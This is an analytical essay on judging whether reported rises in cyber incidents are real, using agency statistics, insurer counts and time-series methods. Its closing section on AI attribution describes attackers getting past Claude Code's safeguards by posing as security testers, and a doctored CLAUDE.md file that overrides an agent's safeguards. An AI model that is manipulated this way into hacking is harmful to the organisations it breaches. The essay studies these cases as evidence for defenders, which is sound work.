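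AI incident databases rely heavily on news coverage. One dramatic event can produce hundreds of articles, which editors must recognise as a single incident. Journalists also look harder for AI involvement afterwards. Anyone using these databases to count AI-assisted crime also has to exclude unauthorised actions by AI agents and attacks on AI systems.

A rise is more convincing when sources that miss different attacks all show it, though they may be recording the same attacks. A single ransomware case can appear in the records of a national agency, an insurer and a response firm, and on a leak site. If each source lists its victims by name, the overlap gives a rough estimate of how many attacks no source recorded. Suppose an agency lists 200 victims, an insurer lists 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The agency has found 20% of the insurer's victims. If it has found the same share of all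 victims, there are about 1,000. Large companies are probably more likely to appear on both lists, in which case the true number is higher.

### The NCSC's reversed doubling

The British NCSC's figures show how misleading one year's change can be. The 2024 figures come from the NCSC's review, and the 2025 figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). The number of incidents for 2026 comes from the NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026), and the other 2026 figures come from ITPro.

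| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents that needed NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents | Share nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

When the 2025 figures came out, Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that exposure to serious impacts was "growing at an alarming pace". In *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, Jarnecki (2025), of the defence think tank RUSI, saw uncertainty about whether British strategy was keeping up with a growing threat. In 2026 there were 80 nationally significant incidents, fewer than in 2024. If they had continued to grow at the 2025 rate, there would have been about 470.

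The doubling may have come partly from staff putting borderline incidents in a higher class than before. Between 2024 and 2025, nationally significant incidents rose by 115 and less serious ones fell by 116, as they would if grading had shifted in this way. Most of the increase was in Category 3, the lowest nationally significant class, which went from 77 incidents to 186.

Some evidence also suggests that attacks did become more serious. The number of "highly significant" (Category 2) incidents rose from 12 to 18, and a mistake at the lower boundary of Category 3 wouldn't affect that count. Advania's *NCSC Annual Review 2025* (2025), a forum post, gives the yearly counts as 1, 4, 12 and 18, which are small but rose every year. The NCSC may also have left more minor cases to others so that its staff could concentrate on serious ones.

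Press reports compared the 204 incidents directly with the previous year's 89, as if the definition had stayed the same. The wording may not have changed, but the totals don't show whether staff applied it equally strictly in all three years, so it is uncertain how much of the doubling was a real increase in incidents.

Grading can't fully explain the fall in 2026, because the number of incidents that needed support also fell, by 92. Reports to the NCSC rose by 6% over the same year, though they remained below the 2024 level. The NCSC supported 25% of reported cases in 2025 and 18% in 2026. Either fewer of the reports were serious, or the agency became more selective about which cases it supported.

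Of the four patterns described earlier, the series looks like a temporary spike, although it has only three annual figures. A claim in 2025 that serious incidents had risen to a lasting higher level would have proved wrong within a year. The rise came before Claude Mythos Preview and the other models of spring 2026, so they can't have caused it.

However, the fall is weak evidence against a later rise. The total of 80 could mean six or seven nationally significant incidents every month, or five a month from September to March and nine a month from April to August, which would be a large jump after Mythos Preview appeared. Monthly figures would show which pattern occurred. The reporting year also ended in August 2026, so the total does not cover the surge that response firms reported in October.

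Quarterly figures from New Zealand's NCSC show the same problem over a shorter period. *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025* reported 110 incidents with the potential to cause national harm, up 96% from 56 in the second quarter. But the second quarter was unusually quiet. *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2025* reported 77 such incidents in the first quarter, and the third-quarter figure was only 43% above that. The number fell to 90 in the fourth quarter, according to *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025*. Incidents that went through the agency's general process fell by 10% in the third quarter, while the serious ones nearly doubled.

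### How twelve months became five

Journalists can also create a false jump by misreporting the period a count covers. In June 2026, Horne gave a lecture at RUSI about attacks on critical national infrastructure, which includes hospitals, power and water. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) says the NCSC managed more than 200 such incidents in the year to May 2026, about 75% of them with suspected links to states. Reuters' *UK says three-quarters of cyberattacks on critical systems are linked to hostile* (2026) also gives the period as a year, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) specifies June 2025 to May 2026.

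Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) gives the period as January to May 2026, which raises the rate from about 17 incidents a month to 40. The headline also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states, but 75% were state-linked, which is 150, or about 12 or 13 a month. Together, the two errors more than triple the rate of state-linked attacks. Particle.news' *UK Critical Infrastructure Hit by 200 State-Linked Cyber Incidents, NCSC Warns* (2026) repeated the five-month period and called the incidents a surge.

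Readers could have spotted the problem at the time, because forty incidents a month is 480 a year and the NCSC's latest annual review had counted only 429 incidents of every kind. A rate that high would have required either a very large rise or a different way of counting. RUSI's account deserves more weight than a news summary because RUSI hosted the lecture and published a transcript.

Shares can also be misreported as growth rates. Nationally significant incidents made up 48% of those the NCSC handled in 2025, but Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* reported a 48% rise. The actual increase was 129%. A record should therefore store the original number, its unit and the exact start and end dates, with percentages calculated from those.

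### The Breaches Survey

The UK government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks organisations about their own experience, so it can include attacks that nobody reported to the NCSC. ITPro's *Depressingly familiar* (2026) gives the 2025/26 results. Some 43% of businesses and 28% of charities had a breach or attack in the past year, and the business figure was about the same as the year before. The survey therefore shows no general surge, but it came out too early to cover October 2026.

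The 43% is the share of businesses that had at least one breach or attack. If each had suffered three attacks rather than one, the figure would be the same. Most of it comes from phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick people into revealing passwords, for example), which 38% of businesses reported. A phishing message can count as an attack even if nobody falls for it, so a large rise in successful intrusions might barely change the figure.

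In the survey, 69% of large businesses reported breaches or attacks, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large businesses have more to steal, but they also have more staff and software to detect attacks. Better detection could therefore raise the survey's figures even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The ransomware figure fell to 1%, after 3% in each of the two previous years. This is evidence against a broad rise in ransomware among British businesses, but rounding makes the size of the fall uncertain. It might have been from 2.5% to 1.4%, or from 3.4% to 0.6%. The 87% rise in ransomware mentioned earlier doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it covers only industrial organisations, which are a small part of the survey's population.

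### Ransomware postings and exploited vulnerabilities

Leak sites and catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities are better suited to dating a rise to a particular month because new entries appear throughout the year. The survey and the NCSC's annual totals can't be used for this.

Ransomware groups usually post the names of victims who haven't paid, so the number of postings depends on how many victims refuse. If a group attacks 100 companies each month and the number that pay before being named falls from 40 to 20, postings rise from 60 to 80 even though attacks haven't increased. Names also tend to appear after negotiations have failed, which may be weeks after the intrusion. Some groups repost old victims or invent new ones, so each name needs checking.

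Police action can change the count too. In 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took control of the infrastructure of LockBit, then the leading ransomware group. When a large group's site goes offline, postings may fall even if its members keep attacking under another name. A monthly chart should show each group's figures and mark the dates of takedowns.

Leak sites also miss most of the incidents a national agency handles. In the NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* (2024), only 20 of the year's 430 incidents involved ransomware, while 347 involved data theft.

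A catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, such as the one kept by the US cyber security agency CISA, normally lists each flaw once, whether attackers used it on one server or 10,000. It can show that attackers are exploiting a wider range of flaws, but not that they have more victims. Some flaws enter the catalogue years after attackers first used them, so for a monthly series it is better to group flaws by the month of first known exploitation than by the date of entry, with the same allowance for late reports as for incidents.

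A count of newly discovered flaws cannot replace an incident record. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Yet at the start of November 2026, experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. If monthly discoveries rose from 1,000 to 3,000 while attackers still exploited 20, the share exploited would fall from 2% to 0.7%.

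The experts' view is a judgement, not a monthly count, and late reports could still change it. It is consistent with the accounts of response firms that told Reuters of a sharp rise in breaches in October, because an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Horne's warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents was a forecast for the coming months, so it isn't evidence that the rise had already begun.

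## Testing whether a rise in incidents is more than a cluster

Incident counts go up and down even when records are perfect and nothing about attackers or defenders has changed. A rise is evidence of a change only if it is larger than this ordinary variation. The size of that variation depends heavily on how often a single cause hits many victims at once.

Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributed "a significant number" of incidents to AI. The two counts can help show whether the rise was unusual, but not whether she is right about the cause.

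### The comparison under a Poisson model

The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which applies when incidents happen independently at a constant average rate. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. If incidents average 48 a fortnight, about 19 in 20 fortnights will have between 34 and 62.

The October count is 105 / 48 ≈ 2.19 times the May count. The margin of error is easiest to calculate for the logarithm of this ratio, whose standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is

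√(1/105 + 1/48) ≈ 0.174

The 95% interval for the ratio is then 2.19 × e^(±1.96 × 0.174), or about 1.55 to 3.08. If the Poisson model were right, the rate of incidents would almost certainly have risen by at least half, and two fortnights with the same true rate would differ by this much in fewer than one in 100,000 comparisons.

Marsh's *UK Cyber Claims 2025* reports a record 668 notifications from British clients, 8% more than in 2024. The same formula gives an interval of about 0.97 to 1.20 for the ratio of the two years' counts, which includes 1, so chance alone could explain the rise.

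### Overdispersion

Incidents are rarely independent. Suppose 40 of Marsh's clients run the same file-sharing program, and attackers discover a flaw in it. All 40 may report an intrusion within days because of that one flaw. Such clusters make monthly counts vary more than they would if incidents were independent, which is called overdispersion. The usual measure is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, which is 1 for a Poisson distribution.

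The standard error grows with the square root of the ratio of the variance to the mean. If the variance is four times the mean, the standard error is twice what it would be if the two were equal, and the interval is much wider.

| Variance divided by mean | 95% interval for Marsh's ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 (Poisson) | 1.55 to 3.08 |
| 2 | 1.35 to 3.55 |
| 4 | 1.10 to 4.33 |
| 6 | 0.95 to 5.05 |

Once the variance is more than about 5.25 times the mean, the interval includes 1, which means no change at all.

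A small share of large campaigns is enough to produce such values. If 19 campaigns in 20 hit one client each and the other hits ten, the variance of the number of victims is about 4.1 times the mean. If one campaign in ten hits ten clients and the rest hit one, it is about 5.7 times the mean.

Marsh has seen several such events. It links a busy third quarter in Britain in 2023 to the MOVEit breach, which affected many organisations, and another in 2024 to a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike. Marathe (2026) reports in the trade publication The Insurer that notifications from American and Canadian clients fell by 29% in 2025, probably in part because no comparable event affected so many clients at once. The fall is weak evidence of how often attackers tried to break in, particularly since the CrowdStrike failure wasn't an attack.

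Notifications to insurers can also cluster when intrusions don't. Marsh's *Europe Cyber Claims Report 2025* attributes a 22% rise in notifications in Germany partly to clients who notified their insurers as a precaution. Alarming news, such as news of the PHP flaws in October 2026, might also prompt precautionary notifications.

If the record says which flaw or campaign caused each incident, we can check for a cluster directly. Suppose a single flaw accounted for 40 of the 105 incidents in October. The remaining 65 would be 1.35 times the May count, with a Poisson interval of 0.93 to 1.97. That would be weak evidence of a general rise. (A fair comparison would also remove any large cluster from May.)

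Without those labels, we need more fortnights to estimate the overdispersion. Suppose six earlier fortnights had 60, 85, 52, 71, 97 and 55 incidents. Their mean is 70, and the squared distances from it add up to 1,604. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of fortnights, gives a variance of about 321, or 4.6 times the mean. Six fortnights give only a rough estimate, but using it is much better than assuming a Poisson distribution.

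CNA gives no figures for other fortnights, so the best available guide to how much incident counts normally vary is research on data breaches. In *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) counted large hacking breaches in the US in six-month periods and found that the variance grew from 2 to 3.5 times the mean between 2005 and 2017. Even if fortnightly counts varied that much relative to their mean, Marsh's rise would still be larger than chance could easily explain.

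But the researchers used a negative binomial distribution, in which the variance is the mean plus the mean squared divided by a constant, here about 15. The ratio of variance to mean therefore rises with the mean. For fortnights that average 76 incidents, this ratio would be about 6, and the interval for Marsh's rise would run from 0.99 to 4.9. This doesn't refute the rise, because nobody has shown that the constant for large American breaches applies to Marsh's clients. But a doubling can be either strong or borderline evidence depending on the constant for those clients, which only Marsh can supply.

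### What two fortnights leave open

Even if the rise was real, two counts aren't enough to show what kind of change it was. The four invented series below all match Marsh's figures exactly. Each column gives the count for the second half of the month.

| Pattern | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary spike | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 105 | 60 | 62 |
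| Level shift | 48 | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 105 | 107 | 109 |
| Slope change after July | 48 | 50 | 52 | 70 | 87 | 105 | 123 | 140 |
| Steady growth, no break | 48 | 59 | 71 | 82 | 94 | 105 | 116 | 128 |

The summer counts would show whether the rise was gradual or sudden, and the November and December counts would show whether it was a brief spike or a lasting increase.

Comparing October with May also confuses seasonal variation with lasting change. Among Marsh's British clients, the third and fourth quarters were the busiest in both 2024 and 2025. If the same is true of the clients in the October figures, part of the rise may happen every year.

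A comparison with the previous October avoids this problem but can't distinguish a jump from steady growth. The security company Rapid7 had 41% more incidents in October 2026 than a year earlier, which one of its executives described to Reuters as "a year-long climb in volume". Growth of 2.9% a month would produce that increase without a sudden jump. Marsh's rise is harder to explain by steady growth, because the count would have had to grow 17% every month from May to October.

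Real data can also combine a temporary spike with a lasting rise. Claims from Marsh's British clients fell after the MOVEit spike of 2023 but stayed about a third above the level of 2020 to 2022, according to Insurance Business' *Marsh reports drop in UK cyber claims, but activity remains elevated*. An analyst could have overestimated the lasting rise by looking only at 2023, or missed it by looking only at the fall that followed.

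### An interrupted time-series model

With a longer record, we can estimate the jump, the change in growth and the seasonal pattern together. Interrupted time series, the method that researchers used to study Italy's smoking ban, can be written for monthly incident counts as

log(expected incidents) = log(clients) + a + b·t + season + c·after + d·after·(t − t₀)

Here, t is the month number, t₀ is the first month after the proposed break, and "after" is 0 before t₀ and 1 from t₀ on.

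The offset, log(clients), turns the count into a rate per client. If Marsh had 10% more clients in October than in May, that rate would have risen by a factor of 1.99 instead of 2.19.

The coefficient b measures the old growth rate, so a value of 0.02 means incidents per client were growing by about 2% a month. The season term either adjusts each calendar month separately or fits a smooth wave that repeats every 12 months. Either way, the record should cover several years, because data from a single October can't show how much of that month's rise is seasonal.

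The last two terms measure the break, with c capturing a shift in level and d a change in slope. If c is 0.405, incidents jumped by 50% at t₀, because e^0.405 ≈ 1.5. If d is 0.03, monthly growth rose by about 3 percentage points. To allow for a temporary spike, we can add a term that applies only to the first high month, so that c measures the rise in later months.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues multiply "after" by t instead of by t − t₀. This model fits equally well, but the jump at the break is then c + d·t₀, so c is easy to misread. If the break is in month 36 and d is 0.02, a series with no jump has a c of −0.72, which looks like a sudden fall of about half.

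The model also has to allow for overdispersion. One method keeps the Poisson estimates and widens their intervals, as with Marsh's figures, and another uses a negative binomial distribution instead. The amount of overdispersion has to be estimated from the series itself, because it varies so much between series. In *Volume and Structure of Maxillofacial Trauma Before, During, and After COVID-19 Restrictions*, a study of facial injuries, the dispersion ratio was 1.76. In *Can dual active ingredient Interceptor® G2 insecticide-treated net (ITN) replace indoor residual spraying (IRS) efficiently?*, which modelled monthly malaria cases, it was about 118.

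Incident counts in neighbouring months also tend to be similar, for instance because one campaign continues across both. Ten such months contain less information than ten independent ones, so the analysis should check for this correlation after adjusting for season.

### How many later months each conclusion needs

Showing that a count is unusual takes at least one month of data after the suspected change, and telling a level shift from a spike takes at least two. Telling a slope change from a level shift takes at least three, because a line always fits two points perfectly. Random variation usually makes the wait much longer than these minimums.

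The table gives rough requirements for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the conventional 5% significance level. The requirements are for an invented series that averages 100 incidents a month, with a variance four times the mean.

| Conclusion | Bare minimum of later months | Months for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|
| One month was unusually high | 1 | 1, if the rise is about 60% |
| The rise was a level shift and not a spike | 2 | 3 for a rise of 50%; 10 for a rise of 20% |
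| Growth changed, beyond any level shift | 3 | 9 if each month adds 10 more incidents than before; 13 if it adds 5 |

By this standard, it would take until the end of December 2026 to distinguish a 50% level shift that began in October from a spike. A 20% shift would take until the end of July 2027. These dates are optimistic because they assume that we know the old trend and seasonal pattern exactly and that the months are independent.

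Researchers disagree about how long a series has to be. *The development, implementation and evaluation of clinical pathways for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* planned to use 36 months on each side of the break for most outcomes, with a minimum of six for some others. *The performance of interrupted time series designs with a limited number of time points* found that far fewer can be enough in simple cases, but not when there are several interventions or the trend is curved. *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length* (Linden, 2025) simulated series of 10 to 100 periods and found that effects had to be larger to be detected in shorter series, and that changes in level were generally easier to detect than changes in trend.

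A longer baseline can be misleading if it includes data from before the trend changed. But a short series can miss a real change, so finding no significant change in three months is poor evidence that nothing changed. *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research using interrupted time series analysis* makes the same point about studies that are too small.

### Choosing the break after seeing the data

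All these calculations assume that someone chose the break date before looking at the counts. A year has 26 fortnights, so there are 25 dates between them at which a break could start. If nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in 20. The chance that 25 independent tests produce at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%

Tests of neighbouring dates share much of their data, so the chance of at least one false positive would be lower than if the tests were independent, but still well above 5%. Trying several measures, such as calls, confirmed intrusions and ransom demands, raises that chance further.

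Choosing which two fortnights to compare has a similar effect. Suppose the true rate is 75 incidents a fortnight all year, with a variance four times the mean. The busiest of the 26 fortnights would typically have about 109 incidents and the quietest about 41. Comparing those two would show a larger rise than Marsh's, even though the true rate hadn't changed. Under a Poisson distribution, the extremes would be only about 92 and 58, so a false rise that large requires both clustering and selection. CNA's article doesn't give Marsh's reason for choosing May for the comparison.

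Change-point methods look for a shift whose date is unknown. They try every possible date, keep the one that most improves the fit, and correct for having tried so many. One way to make this correction is to remove the trend, shuffle what remains many times, and run the same search on each shuffled series. If the best break in the real data is stronger than the best break in 95% of the shuffled series, it is unlikely to come from the search alone. But shuffling also breaks up runs of similar months, so a long campaign can pass this test without being a lasting change.

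*Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* analyzed reports of side effects in Europe in two ways. The researchers specified an immediate step in advance as their main model, and separately ran a program that searched for changes in trend. For cyber attacks, such a search can suggest when something may have changed, but even a well-dated break doesn't identify its cause. A break in the last month or two is especially hard to date because few counts follow it.

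The best way to avoid a false alarm is to write down the dates to test, the measure, the expected pattern and the statistical threshold before seeing the results. The dates should come from outside the incident record, such as the release date of a model or a free attack tool. If an analyst tests 25 dates, a threshold of 0.2% for each test keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%.

Everyone has already seen that October 2026 was a bad month, so it is too late to set a test for that month in advance. But researchers can still use October to form a hypothesis and then test it on later months alone. For instance, they could predict that incidents will stay at least 30% above the old trend from January to June. October's high count couldn't help confirm that prediction.

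### When one loss dominates the total

Losses vary far more than counts because they are heavy-tailed, meaning that some are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. Willis' *Cyber insurance is delivering meaningful financial protection* (2026), which covers 5,500 claims, gives an average ransomware loss of $5.3 million and a largest single loss of more than $500 million. Adding one $500 million loss to a hundred average ones, which would total $530 million, would nearly double the total but raise the count by only 1%. The Binance theft in October 2026 was twelve times larger than that one loss.

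A single theft can double total losses with little effect on the number of incidents, and a cluster can do the opposite. In Willis's data, incidents that began with a supplier accounted for 42% of ransomware notifications but only 5% of costs. S&P Global (2025) describes an attack on the MUSE system that disrupted airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin Brandenburg. Events like this can produce many small and medium claims at dozens of insurers.

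A common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, which applies above some minimum size u:

Pr(size > x) = (x / u)^(−α)

The smaller α is, the more extreme the largest events are. Wheatley and colleagues estimated an α of about 0.35 for American hacking breaches since 2014, measuring size by the number of personal records exposed. At that value, a breach larger than any given size has about a 45% chance of being more than ten times that size, at least until sizes approach those of the largest existing databases. The largest breach in their data exposed 3 billion records, about a fifth of the dataset's total over nearly 13 years.

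When α is below 1, the average of an untruncated Pareto distribution is infinite. In practice, the average size of past breaches is a poor guide to the future, because a single new breach can change it greatly. The 2019 paper's median forecast was that hackers would expose half a billion American records in the second half of 2018, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion.

Financial losses are probably less extreme than numbers of records, because the cost per record falls as breaches grow. One estimate is that cost rises with breach size to the power of 0.76, and another puts the power at 0.3. A breach with 1,000 times as many records would cost about 190 times as much under the first estimate and 8 times as much under the second. If α is 0.35 for breach sizes, it would be about 0.46 or 1.17 for costs. The average is stable only if α is above 1, so researchers would need better cost data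 to tell whether average losses are stable.

### Were data breaches getting worse?

An earlier dispute shows how hard it is to find a trend in such data. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, studied a public list of American data breaches from 2005 to September 2015, compiled by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They used the 2,253 breaches, out of 4,571, for which the list gave the number of records exposed. They separated malicious breaches, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as lost laptops.

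For each group, they modelled the daily number of breaches with a negative binomial distribution and the sizes with a log-normal distribution or a more skewed variant of it. (A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve.) They then compared models with constant averages to models whose averages changed over time, using a measure that rewards a good fit but penalises complexity. Constant averages scored best for both frequency and size. They also found no trend among breaches of at least 500,000 records.

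Security companies had reported large increases over the same period. Edwards and colleagues tested whether chance could produce them by simulating 10,000 sets of yearly totals from their model, which had no trend. The number of exposed records rose by 282% or more in 17.6% of the simulated year-to-year changes. This is plausible, since one or two huge breaches can determine a year's total.

Their other simulation result is more doubtful. They report that the number of breaches rose by 62% or more in 14% of year-to-year changes. But the daily rates in the same paper imply about 206 breaches a year, with a standard deviation of about 16 if the days are independent, as the model assumes. A 62% rise would then be extremely rare. Either the simulation included another source of variation or the 14% figure is wrong, so it isn't reliable evidence that large jumps in incident counts are normal.

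Wheatley and colleagues reached a different conclusion about hacking. They combined the same list with another database, extended it to September 2017, and kept only breaches of more than 10,000 records. Hacking breaches of that size grew by about 8% a year, and those of more than a million records by about 19%. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) had also found that the largest breaches were becoming more extreme, with α falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

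The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. Edwards and colleagues grouped hacking with insider theft and card fraud, which made up 40% of their malicious breaches, so a fall in those could hide growth in hacking. Wheatley and colleagues likewise found no increase in breaches of more than 50,000 records when they combined all causes. Their result for hacking is plausible, but the estimate for the largest breaches rests on only 88 cases. Delayed reports also left their last two years incomplete, which would tend to hide growth.

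Both teams fitted smooth trends, so neither tested for a sudden jump. Edwards and colleagues acknowledged that large breaches might very recently have become more common without their model detecting it. In their simulations, breaches as large as those at the insurer Anthem and the dating site Ashley Madison occurred in the same year only 1.08% of the time. They rightly didn't treat this as proof of a change, since they had chosen the pair after both breaches had happened.

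### A short checklist

1. Group the incidents by flaw, supplier and campaign. If one group accounts for the whole rise, it is a cluster, however many victims it has.
2. Compare rates per organisation, for the same season, and use earlier periods to estimate how much the counts normally vary.
3. Call it a lasting rise only if it continues for long enough after the first high month and has several unrelated causes. For a trend, check that the growth rate has changed as well as the level.
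4. Find out who chose the date and the measure, and when. If they chose them after seeing the rise, test the claim on later data.
5. Give total losses with and without the largest event.
6. Treat a single unprecedented event as proof that such an event is possible. It can refute a claim that nobody could do something, but it says very little about frequency. One event in a year is compatible with a true rate of anything from once in 40 years to more than five a year. Breaking a size record isn't proof of a change either, because even if nothing has changed, the latest of ten years has a one in ten chance of containing the largest event.

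## Deciding whether AI made a difference to an attack

Even a lasting rise in incidents with many unrelated causes would not show that AI was responsible. Meredith Schnur of Marsh attributed "a significant number" of October's incidents to AI, which is a claim about individual attacks and needs evidence from those attacks.

### Use, effect and necessity

People who blame AI for an attack may mean any of three different things: that the attackers used it, that it changed the result, or that the attack couldn't have happened without it.

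The Russian state hacking group Fancy Bear used malware called LameHug against Ukraine. LameHug contained prompts for a language model to help it explore infected systems and collect documents. But CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness over ordinary malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*.

AI can also increase the number of attacks without being necessary for any one of them. Suppose a criminal can break into two companies a week alone and ten with an AI agent. He could have carried out any one of the ten break-ins by himself, but without the agent eight of them would not have happened that week. An investigator who asked whether each break-in was possible without AI would answer yes every time and miss the eight additional break-ins.

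Whether AI was necessary also depends on the attacker. A specialist may need no help with an attack that is far beyond a novice, so investigators should consider whether this attacker could have done it without AI, given the same time and money.

### Grades of evidence

The table ranks the evidence that attackers used AI, from strongest to weakest.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
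| Recorded model activity | An AI developer's logs, or session files from the attacker's computer, with the prompts and the commands that followed | Often only one company can see the records, and a command in a log may have failed |
| Forensic traces | Malware that contacts a model; an agent's instruction files on an attacker's server | A trace shows that a tool was there, not how much it contributed |
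| Inference from speed or style | Very fast logins, fluent phishing messages, unfamiliar techniques | Ordinary scripts are fast, and skilled people write well and have new ideas |
| Bare assertion | A statement that AI was involved, without reasons | Nobody can check it |

Even complete logs don't show what the attackers would have achieved without the model, so a high grade establishes only whether they used AI.

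A doctored CLAUDE.md file is one example of a forensic trace. Some coding agents load this file at the start of every session, and Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* describes attackers using it to store instructions that override the agent's safeguards. Finding one on an attacker's server is good evidence that someone prepared an agent for misuse. Traces of the tools alone are weaker evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch has tracked 8,105 machines running ARTEX and similar frameworks. These frameworks began as legitimate testing tools, so some of the machines may belong to defenders, and the count doesn't measure how many victims there were.

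A lack of evidence that an attacker used AI is hard to interpret because developers have logs only for models they run themselves. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, the developer has no record of it. Incident records should therefore allow "unknown" as well as "yes" and "no".

### GTG-1002, the espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its systems. It described the resulting investigation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and links it to China.

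The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The attackers used Claude Code to scan networks, find vulnerabilities, break in, steal passwords, move between machines and analyse the stolen data. They presented this as legitimate security work to get past the model's safeguards. Human operators set the objectives, reviewed the output and stepped in at key decisions. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and said the attackers succeeded in a "small number of cases".

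The evidence of AI use is of the highest grade, because a developer can see what users ask its model to do. However, the investigators were Anthropic's own threat intelligence team, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. Security researchers criticised the company for not publishing indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, which other defenders could have looked for in their own records. Anthropic also had mixed interests, since the case made its model look powerful and its monitoring look effective, but also revealed that a spy group had misused its product. I find the claim that the attackers used AI credible, but the percentage is much harder to assess.

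The share of an operation's actions carried out by AI does not measure how much the AI contributed to the result. Suppose an AI model carries out 900 of an operation's 1,000 actions. If those 900 would have taken a skilled person 300 hours, the model saved a great deal of labour. If most were failed guesses and a person would have needed only 50 well-chosen actions to achieve the same result, it saved far less. The AI's share is 90% in both cases. The remaining 10% may also include the decisions on which the operation depended.

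The small number of break-ins among about 30 targets doesn't show whether AI helped, because the published figures include no comparison with what the group would have managed by hand. A well-funded espionage group could have attacked 30 organisations without AI, though it would probably have needed more people or more time. GTG-1002 is therefore strong evidence that AI can automate much of a real campaign, but it provides little evidence of how many more victims that automation produced.

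### The breach of nine Mexican government agencies

The Israeli security startup Gambit Security reported that a lone attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Gambit's figures, cited in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the attacker wrote 1,088 prompts, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 live sessions. Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands on the government computers. The attacker also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyse the stolen data and suggest the next targets, then passed its suggestions to Claude.

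These figures average 32 prompts per session and about five commands per prompt. A person was steering throughout, so the attack was heavily automated but not autonomous.

Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a press report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This is good confirmation that someone misused Claude, because Anthropic could check its own logs, but it doesn't confirm Gambit's count of commands or what the attacker stole. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. Their denials concern the theft, so they don't weaken the evidence that the attacker used AI.

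The size of the theft is uncertain too. SC Media reports nearly 195 million taxpayer records along with voter lists and other files, while The Straits Times reports 400 million records of all kinds.

If Gambit's account is broadly right, AI probably changed the result. One person handled a volume of data that would normally require a team of analysts, and Claude reportedly identified 20 security flaws that the attacker used. The attacker's identity and skill are unknown, so the type of uplift is unclear. It would be throughput uplift if the attacker was an experienced penetration tester, who might have found the same flaws in a few more weeks, but capability uplift if the attacker was a novice, who might have found none. A skilled team could almost certainly have carried out the attack without AI.

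### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. The next day, The National reported that there was no evidence of AI use. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at the cyber security firm Immunefi, saw "no sign" of it. Bhaskar Dasgupta of the Middle East Stablecoin Association said he wouldn't blame AI without evidence.

The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes Binance's own account, published on 3 November. In June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. Binance replaced his computer and credentials, but the attackers had learned about his role and colleagues. In September, they posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and persuaded another employee to download a malicious coding assignment.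 On 20 October, they used that employee's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices. One device had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to run the script that emptied the wallets.

The early statements were reasonable at the time, because they described what investigators had found after one day. "No evidence of AI" became out of date once Binance traced the intrusion back to June. Anyone who coded the case as "no AI" on 30 October would have had to change the entry four days later.

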